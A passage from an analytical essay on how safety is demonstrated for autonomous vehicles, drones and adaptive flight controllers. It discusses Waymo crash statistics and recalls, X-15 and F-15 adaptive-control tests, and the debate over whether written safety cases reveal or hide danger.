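The last step is the easiest to dispute, but it matters little. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. The airbag figures, which do not include this correction, also show an 82 per cent reduction.

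The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with it shows whether Waymo improves on present traffic, which is easier than matching a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

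The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians. They had only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't show which vehicle hit the other.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that the regulator NHTSA requires, and lets others download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin. The institute's figures cover earlier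 years and include less serious crashes, so the two results are compatible. Together they make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on these streets than human drivers do.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5.2 per cent chance of causing none over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95 per cent confidence threshold. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to reach that threshold. The national rate is also only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.

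The category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths. The published rates imply three such crashes for Waymo, against about 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95 per cent. With so few events, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one. Two more serious crashes would lower the measured reduction to 91 per cent.

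Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this assumes that about the same share of serious crashes is fatal for both groups. A driverless car could have an unusual fault that rarely causes a crash but usually kills someone when it does. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

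### How Waymo's safety case uses the crash data

Waymo decides before each release whether its cars are safe enough, and it doesn't use the crash record to do so. The top claim of its safety case is that the system presents no unreasonable risk. It divides the possible hazards along several dimensions and sets acceptance criteria for them. It then tests each candidate release with methods that cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service.

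One of these methods compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics. The safety case explains the methods, gives the test results and includes an independent analysis of whether the approval process is appropriate.

Crash data later provide a check on that process. If releases that met the criteria go on to have few crashes, Waymo has more reason to trust the same criteria for the next release or city. Waymo is building a record that links good process to good results, which learned components have so far lacked, though only for its own process. Because this record pools crashes from all of Waymo's software releases, it is better evidence about the process than about the software now on the road.

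### Closed freeway lanes

In early November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said that repeatedly driving into places where people were working posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

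Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). About a week after the ban, it filed two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy.

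Waymo had already tried to fix this fault. After similar incidents in April and May, it paused freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* records that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. Its cars were entering closures again less than five months later.

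None of this affects the 82 per cent figure, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Even if it included them, the overall injury rate could fail to reveal a fault like this. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a closure, and a car is 100 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles. Chance alone typically moves a count of 180 crashes by about 7 per cent, so nobody would notice a rise of 1 per cent. The average would hide the danger to road workers, much as a good average in the SMIRK tests hid the danger to the construction worker.

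Waymo's cars have also had specific faults on city streets, even while their overall injury rate was far below that of human drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December 2025, describes cars that stopped for a school bus but sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026.

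Supporters of measurement can reply that operation exposed these faults. Waymo's safety committee reviewed the April incidents, and California acted in November before anyone was hurt. On this view, developers should count rule violations and near misses as well as crashes. Violations and near misses are more frequent than crashes, so they give an earlier warning.

Operational logs need interpretation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can interrupt the driving software. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Logs may also record that the monitor failed without recording whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad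 show that even a cautious analysis of such coarse records can dangerously overestimate the system's reliability.

The same statistics apply to a repair. To be 95 per cent confident that its updated cars would enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would have needed to test them at about 3,000 closures without any of them entering one. A few months without an incident is weak evidence if the cars met only a few hundred closures. Engineers can reach a conclusion sooner if they know why the fault occurred and can show that the change removes the cause. To do that, they have to examine the car's inner workings, which counting crashes was supposed to make less important.

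### Evidence that arrives after exposure

Collecting operational evidence exposes people to a vehicle before anyone knows how dangerous it is. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would cause about three deaths, on average, in the 275 million miles of the RAND test. A fleet ten times as deadly would cause its first death after about 9 million miles on average, or five months with 100 cars running constantly. Operating a small fleet would therefore reveal a very dangerous design fairly early, but only by harming people.

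Developers can limit this risk by starting with a small deployment and expanding it in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which the fleet drives, at each stage, only as far as conservative Bayesian inference from the evidence so far supports. Each safe stage justifies a longer one, but the first stage still needs evidence from another source.

Delaying release can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier release prevented more harm. This is a strong argument for releasing a car known to be slightly safer, but the developer has to establish that it is safer before release, when the crash record that could confirm it doesn't exist yet.

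### Miles driven somewhere else

A fleet's crash rate reflects the roads and weather in which it drove. Waymo's five cities get little snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Popov's main objection to the RAND approach is that it uses one rate for all conditions. He gives each condition *i* its own accident rate *r*ᵢ and weights it by the share of miles *w*ᵢ driven in that condition:

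*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

Suppose a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in dry weather and 2 in rain. In a city where 5 per cent of miles are wet, its overall rate is 0.575. In a city where half are wet, the same car has a rate of 1.25, more than twice as high. To predict this increase before moving to the wetter city, a developer needs the separate rates, not just the average.

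In Popov's model, the estimated risk can rise without an accident if a fleet starts to drive more in conditions where it has little experience, because the model then gives more weight to the most uncertain rates. A single average would not show this change, because it would improve with every safe mile.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence from one city carries over to another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles there to show the same. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, the car needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million it would need with no earlier evidence. This odd result comes from the worst-case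 prior, which treats the remaining 20 per cent of doubt as a case in which the car was nearly perfect in the first city and unsafe in the second, so good results in the first do nothing to reduce the doubt.

### Why drones have so little evidence

Few drone operators will ever fly 30 million hours. A company with 100 drones, each flying two hours a day, would need about 410 years. A small manufacturer that has flown 1,000 hours without an accident can rule out only rates above about one accident in 330 hours. There is also no obvious human benchmark, because police crash records can't be used to estimate how often human pilots would injure someone while delivering parcels to gardens by drone.

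Operators can demonstrate safety in fewer hours by measuring an event that happens more often than injury, such as a crash. Suppose a drone is allowed to injure someone at most once in ten million hours, and one crash in 1,000 hits a person. The drone can then crash at most once in 10,000 hours, which takes about 30,000 hours without a crash to show. A company with 100 drones could fly those hours in five months if each drone flew about two hours a day.

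The operator then also has to justify the figure of one crash in 1,000. It depends on how many people are outdoors, where the drone is likely to fall and whether a parachute opens, so it comes from the same kind of analysis as the barriers. The figure may be wrong for the crashes that matter most. A drone that loses power at a random point on its route will probably miss everyone, but one whose camera system fails to detect a person during a delivery is already directly above them.

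*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that developers could also gather evidence by testing the complete system. Enough testing may be feasible if they can automate it or have a simulation they can trust, as might be the case for a drone that inspects an empty field. For the garden-delivery drone, the simulation would need realistic people, clothing, pets and washing lines.

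## Whether a safety case survives a system that changes

A drone operator who flies 30,000 hours without a crash has evidence about one version of the drone. If the drone changes, the operator has to argue that those hours still count.

Engineers disagree about whether approval of one version of a system can cover its later behaviour. Some want a fresh approval for every change, because test results apply only to the version tested. Others want an assessor to approve, just once, the method of changing the system and the limits on what that method may produce. One argument for this is that slow approval also delays fixes, such as Waymo's for cars that started moving again beside a stopped school bus.

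Much depends on how quickly the system changes, because this determines who can check the new behaviour before people are exposed to it.

| Change | Time available | Who can check the new behaviour first |
|---|---|---|
| A flight controller adjusts its own settings | Fractions of a second | Nobody, so engineers must assess the adjustment rule in advance |
| A drone reconfigures after losing a sensor | Seconds or minutes | Software on board, using reasoning that people approved earlier |
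| A fleet receives a retrained model | Weeks or months | The developer and an assessor |

### A proof that covers settings nobody has seen

A very small adaptive controller shows how approval could cover later behaviour. Let *x* be an error that the controller should remove, such as a drone's tilt away from level. The error changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*,

where *u* is the correction from the motors. If *a* is positive, an uncorrected error grows. Engineers don't know *a*, perhaps because damage has changed it. The controller applies *u* = −*kx*, where the gain *k* sets the strength of the correction. Any fixed *k* above *a* would work, but since *a* is unknown, the controller keeps raising *k* for as long as it sees an error:

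d*k*/d*t* = *gx*².

The positive number *g* sets the speed of adaptation.

To prove that the error dies away, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and never increases, much like the energy of a swing that nobody pushes. They pick any number *k*\* greater than *a* and define

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2*g*).

Its rate of change is

d*V*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *k*\*)*x*² = −(*k*\* − *a*)*x*².

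The changing gain *k* has cancelled out, and the result is never positive. *V* therefore never rises above its starting value, which keeps both *x* and *k* within bounds. *V* also can't fall below zero, so the total of *x*² over the whole flight is at most *V*(0)/(*k*\* − *a*). If the error kept returning to some noticeable size, the total would eventually exceed that limit, because *x* can't change infinitely fast. The error must therefore settle at zero.

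The controller never uses *k*\*, which appears only in the proof. The proof holds for every value of *a*, including values that no test flight has produced, and this is the best argument for approving an adaptation rule instead of each setting. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the error stays small along the way. With *a* = 1, *g* = 1, an initial error of 1 and an initial gain of 0, the error grows to about 1.41 before decaying to zero, and the gain settles at about 2.41.

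### How sensor noise breaks the proof

The proof assumes that the controller measures *x* perfectly. A real sensor gives *y* = *x* + *n*, where *n* is noise, so the gain follows d*k*/d*t* = *gy*². Because *gy*² is never negative, the gain can't fall, and noise keeps raising it even when the drone is level. If the noise in each reading is independent and has a typical (root-mean-square) size *σ*, then *y*² is at least *σ*² on average, so the gain rises by at least *gσ*² per second on average, without limit.

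With *g* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the gain rises by at least 0.01 per second. A controller that takes fifty readings a second holds each correction for 0.02 seconds. With *a* = 1, it becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 100, because each correction then overshoots to a larger error on the other side. The gain reaches that level in less than three hours. A ten-minute test flight would raise it by about 6 and would probably show no problem. Once the instability begins, the larger errors raise the gain even faster.

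Engineers can cap the gain, stop adapting when the error falls inside a "dead zone", or let the gain leak, using d*k*/d*t* = *gx*² − *λk*. Each fix changes what they can prove. For example, with a leak rate of *λ* = 0.01 and no noise, the error settles at √(*λa*/*g*) = 0.1 instead of zero.

The assumption that motors and control surfaces deliver whatever the controller commands can also fail in real flight, because their output is limited in size and in how fast it can change. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) describes simulated flight at 500 feet per second in which an adaptive controller became unstable when its adaptation rule ignored these limits. The paper proposes a controller whose rule accounts for them.

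### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. After launch from a bomber, it could climb above 350,000 feet, where control surfaces have almost no air to push against, and land about twelve minutes later. No single controller gain suited the whole flight, so one of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that instability was close, and then held the gain near that level.

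NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights made with the system. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. The handling didn't change when engineers added or removed wing-tip pods, or when they once coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material. But because the controller compensated so well for changes, it also masked useful information. Pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, and they missed the familiar changes in feel as the aircraft slowed down.

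The method depended on detecting the small oscillation. Large commands could saturate the electronics and mask it, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, so a pitch command could use all of that rate and leave none for roll. NASA describes two flights in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

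On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight and went into a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. After 17 seconds, the aircraft broke up and Adams died.

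Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation, which they think Adams could probably have prevented by switching off the adaptive controller. They also attribute the accident partly to the electrical fault that started it, and think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission when signs of trouble appeared. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

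The experiment is as relevant to the dispute as the controller. The crew was using the experiment's moving probe at high altitude for the first time, and managers had not required environmental tests because they did not regard such equipment as critical to flight. A reviewer who looked only for changes to the flight controls would have missed the change that mattered. The 64 earlier flights were also weak evidence of safety, because at the usual 95% confidence level they ruled out only loss rates above about one flight in 21.

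A better controller might have helped. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof and accounts for actuator limits. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while the modern controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. Their result does not support so broad a claim, because they tested one representation of one fault in a simulation that did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

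The adaptive controller planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

### Neural networks on NASA's F-15

From 2006, NASA tested a more ambitious controller on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Its neural networks adjusted their weights in flight to compensate for damage, without information about what had failed. A Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the weights and the tracking error would stay within bounds. To simulate damage, engineers locked one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll.

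Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report mixed results from formation flying. The pitch response generally improved, and in one case the networks cut unwanted rolling by 30 per cent. But one pilot experienced a side-to-side oscillation in which his corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. He twice rated the sideways handling 7 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

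Part of the cause was the dead zones that engineers had added as a safeguard to keep the networks from adapting to small errors. They had set these at 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulated flight. The roll errors during the oscillation stayed inside the dead zone, so the network didn't make a correction that, according to later analysis, would have restored the normal roll response. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes wanted a smaller dead zone but warned that it could make the system too sensitive.

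*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports a problem like the rising gain in the small controller. One network input came from the same error that drove the learning, so the two usually had the same sign and the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Delays of about 0.05 seconds between computers kept the error from disappearing. The growing weight raised the effective gain until the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation made the weight grow faster. Engineers needed weight limits and large dead zones to contain the problem.

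They then removed that input, simplified the dead zones, slowed learning during violent manoeuvres and made the weights decay. With the stabilator locked, pilots' average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the revised ones. There were few ratings, and pilots also improve with practice. In the earlier tests, one pilot rated the same failure 5 on his first attempt and 3 on a later day, both without the networks, so practice alone produced as large a change as the redesign. The measured errors are better evidence. In one type of turn, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation and 7 with the revised networks.

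NASA relied on the conventional flight computers for safety, not on the proof. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how these computers could disconnect the networks and take over. At first they did so whenever the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as speed, attitude and acceleration. In a simulated fault where a network suddenly commanded a full pitch-up, this safeguard reacted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

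The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. If the command kept moving in one direction until it reached the edge of the window, learning stopped. A fraction of a second later, the flight computers disconnected the network. In the same simulated fault, the limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g.

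Bosworth later reported that turbulence and sensor noise had not harmed the learning in flight, and that only very aggressive pilot inputs had triggered safety disconnections. Careful engineering can evidently control the effect of noise for the length of a test flight. But in piloted simulator tests of the revised system, Larson and colleagues saw four weights in the yaw network grow throughout each test. The weights stayed small, but the tests were too short to show what would happen over hundreds of hours.

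### Certificates with conditions

A drone that loses a sensor during a mission can change in fewer ways than a controller whose gains change continuously, so engineers can assess many of the possible changes in advance. ConSerts, the conditional safety certificates from the tractor and baler example, are based on this idea. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* explains that each certificate links a guarantee to the demands that must be met for it to hold.

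A certificate for the parcel drone might permit a descent only if

camera works ∧ (laser scanner works ∨ operator watches the video).

These three conditions can combine in eight ways, and three of those combinations permit the descent. Before approval, the developer provides evidence that each of these three combinations is safe. If the scanner then fails over a garden, the drone checks whether an operator is watching. If none is, it falls back on a weaker guarantee, perhaps that it can fly home safely at 50 metres.

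The approval still applies when the drone's position within the certificate changes, because the certificate never changes. Schneider lists sensor failures, changes in what partner systems can do, and weather that reduces visibility or grip among the uncertainties that a vehicle can resolve while operating. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Amorim, Ratasich and colleagues combined an extended form of ConSerts with automatic reconfiguration in an automotive case study.

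The method works only for variants that someone has foreseen. On the X-15, for example, nobody would have written "no arcing in the wing-tip experiment" as a condition. The vehicle must also be able to determine whether each condition holds. A self-test can detect a dead camera, but it probably won't reveal that a working detector misses people in unfamiliar clothing.

### Regenerating the safety case

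ENTRUST, described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), has the system produce new evidence each time it reconfigures. Before release, engineers verify the software that manages the adaptation and write a partial safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, leaving gaps for evidence that doesn't exist yet. In operation, the system updates a probability model from its measurements, checks which configurations meet the requirements, chooses one and fills the gaps with the results of those checks.

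Suppose the wind rises while the parcel drone is on its way, and the chance of its battery falling below the reserve must be no more than 3 per cent. The updated model gives a 2 per cent chance for each remaining leg. Completing the delivery takes three more legs, so the total chance is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. Returning home takes one leg, so the drone turns back and records the 2 per cent figure as evidence. But if the true figure is 4 per cent per leg, the flight home also exceeds the limit, and the new safety case relies on a wrong estimate even though its arithmetic is correct.

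ENTRUST was evaluated on a simulated underwater vehicle and a foreign-exchange trading service. The method assumes that the system under control and its requirements are correct, but most of an assessor's doubts about a vehicle with a learned detector would concern those assumptions.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, want one safety case to last through design, operation and later updates. They cite a survey which found that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. Their framework would work as follows:

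1. During design, engineers prove properties of a model, and software turns the results into a safety argument.
2. In operation, monitors check the assumptions behind each claim. If one fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 0.95, the claim reopens.
3. After an update, software follows the links from the changed model to the claims and sorts them into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then replace the missing evidence, giving priority according to safety and cost.

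Only the design phase has been built so far. It was tried on models of an example robot that patrols a nuclear store, slowing down when radiation reaches a warning level and stopping at a critical level. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the software reruns the probability checks and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. People still add the links for later phases by hand. Learned components and adaptive behaviour are future work.

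Automatic regeneration prevents copying errors and stale results, but it can't correct a badly chosen property. One of the robot's properties is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode, but its formula requires only that, at some point in the mission, the radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in that mode. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored the second would pass. Each regenerated safety case would repeat the mistake, even though its verification result was up to date and correct for the formula as written.

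### Why old miles do not simply carry over

When a programmer changes a few lines of ordinary code, the links between requirements and code show which tests to repeat. A retrained network has no such links, and every weight may have changed, so the developer has to compare the behaviour of the old and new versions instead.

Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, like Waymo's, and the developer wants to show that a retrained version is no more than 10 per cent worse. Using only the new version's miles, this would take about 400 million miles, with about 270 injury crashes. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and is updated every six weeks covers 30 million miles with each version and has about 20 injury crashes, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 44 per cent either way in the estimated crash rate.

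Comparing the old and new versions can recover some of the old evidence. Suppose the developer replays recorded drives and finds that both versions would act alike on 98 per cent of miles. To raise the overall rate by 10 per cent, or 0.067 injury crashes per million miles, the new version would need at least 0.067 / 0.02 = 3.35 per million miles on the other 2 per cent. About 0.9 million miles in those conditions without an injury crash would rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. The fleet would have to drive 45 million ordinary miles to cover that many by chance, but test drivers could seek those conditions out.

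This calculation depends on the 98 per cent figure, which comes from recordings of the old version driving. Once the new version brakes a little later or takes a different lane, it enters situations that the recordings don't contain. Small differences may also matter, so the developer has to justify what counts as acting alike.

The calculation by Zhao and colleagues for moving a car to a second city also applies to a new version of the system. Most of the old evidence carries over only if the assessor is almost certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

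### What regression tests and staged release restore

Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Larson and colleagues repeated selected tests after correcting the F-15's configuration files. A learned detector's total score is a poor measure of what an update has changed. Suppose the old version missed 100 people in 10,000 test images and the new one misses 80. The new version may have found 50 of those 100 but missed 30 people the old version found. If those 30 are all road workers, the update has made the car more dangerous for road workers despite the better score.

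Developers should therefore examine every new failure. If there are none in 10,000 independent cases from real conditions, the rate of new failures is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Some of the cases must be new each time, for the same reason that, under AMLAS, developers do not see the final test data. The test set should also include every known incident, although passing one shows only that the car handles that scene. For example, after Waymo's first update for closed freeway lanes, its cars still entered later closures.

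Staged release limits the harm from whatever these tests miss. If 1 per cent of the fleet above receives the update, those vehicles together drive 50,000 miles in the first week. Even a version ten times as dangerous as the old one would have a 28 per cent chance of causing an injury crash that week. A first week without an injury crash is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe. The main benefit of staged release is that few people are exposed to the new version while least is known about it.

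Hard braking is more informative in the first week. If the old version brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, the small group should record about 50 such events, and a doubling to 100 would be obvious. The developer then has to find out whether the new version is causing more danger or reacting better to danger that was already there. Staging also works only if the first cars drive in the conditions the update affects, so a release that starts on city streets provides no evidence about freeway closures.

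### What would settle the dispute

On present evidence, an approval can cover later behaviour if the assessor has examined the limits of that behaviour and a reliable mechanism enforces them. ConSerts meet this condition for variants that engineers have foreseen. NASA's F-15 met it for supervised test flights, more because of the floating limiter than the stability proof. A retrained driving model does not meet it, because nobody has shown in advance what retraining can change. Each release therefore needs its own safety argument, even if much of the evidence comes from earlier versions.

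For adaptive controllers, this assessment could change with tests that run for as long as the controller operates between resets, with realistic noise, delays and saturated actuators. If the gains or weights stopped drifting, or the limiter caught every case in which they kept drifting, there would be much less reason to doubt approval of the adaptation rule.

Independent engineers could test software that regenerates a safety case by changing a real vehicle and checking whether the software reopens every claim the change affects. If it did so for 60 representative changes in a row, it would probably fail on fewer than 5 per cent of such changes. The changes should include some that look irrelevant, like the experiment on the X-15's wing tip.

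For retrained fleets, a developer could publish a prediction before each update of how much safer or more dangerous the cars will become in each kind of situation, and later publish what happened. Sixty updates in a row without an unpredicted deterioration would support the same 5 per cent limit, but on the share of bad updates that pass the developer's checks. At one update every six weeks, that would take about seven years. The fleet would also have to be large enough for the developer to detect a deterioration before the next update.

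## Whether a written argument shows safety or only persuades

A safety case can be wrong even if the vehicle never changes. Critics think asking engineers to argue for safety makes them worse at noticing danger, while supporters think a written argument is the best way to let others find mistakes. The dispute matters more for learned components than for conventional software, because the evidence about them is weaker and the safety claims depend more on the reasoning that connects them to that evidence.

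### Looking for support

The best-known critic of written safety arguments is Nancy Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from her work at MIT. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe," she writes, whether or not it is. She blames confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to interpret evidence in its favour. Even honest engineers whose job is to show that the parcel drone is safe will collect its successful detection trials, and may never ask who was missing from the footage.

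Leveson wants engineers to look for hazards early and design them out. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports a talk in which she said that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe was using it wrongly. For certification, she prefers a required process. Leveson (2014) explains in *NYTimes*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, that developers who must follow set steps don't choose what to show the regulator, so she thinks they avoid the bias that comes with that choice. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the FAA.

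A set process removes one opportunity for bias, but the people following it still have to judge which failures are plausible and how bad they would be. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under such a process, and Rushby, at SRI, traces the MCAS flaws to how Boeing applied ARP 4754A, the guideline for developing complex aircraft systems.

### The Nimrod safety case

Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, a danger that dated from design decisions in the 1960s.

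The aircraft had a recent safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The case left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

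The review attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. They were written to show that an aircraft was safe, not to find what might make it unsafe, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. He also saw diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort.

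The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that a safety case can do harm, since people relied on a document that was wrong, but it is weaker evidence against safety cases in general. Leveson says in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors and calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He also concluded, in a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them short, having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them, and renaming them "risk cases".

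### Attacking an argument line by line

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil and gas, replies to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem and argues that the answer is a skilled regulator who challenges the safety case rigorously. He adds that detailed rules need the same scrutiny, because they too rest on a claim, namely that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gives no source for it, and he says the published North Sea figures don't support it.

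A regulator can challenge an explicit argument one step at a time. Outsiders can find the two conflicting limits in the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, because the team wrote both down. The team's own inspection missed the conflict, though, so readers can find the mistakes in a written argument only if they read it critically.

In the Nimrod case too, a reader could have rejected the conclusion by counting the open risks, without knowing anything about fuel pipes. But that reader would have needed the full list, and according to the review, as quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, deliberately failed to warn its customer of the extent of the danger.

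### Writing the doubts into the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias. Authors who use it must record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim or a step of reasoning might be wrong, and then either answer each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

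In this framework, Rushby would judge the evidence at the bottom of the argument by how well it supports the claims directly above it. Higher up, however, he wants the smaller claims together to guarantee the larger one by strict logic. A reviewer can therefore look for gaps by asking, at each step, whether all the smaller claims could be true and the larger one still false.

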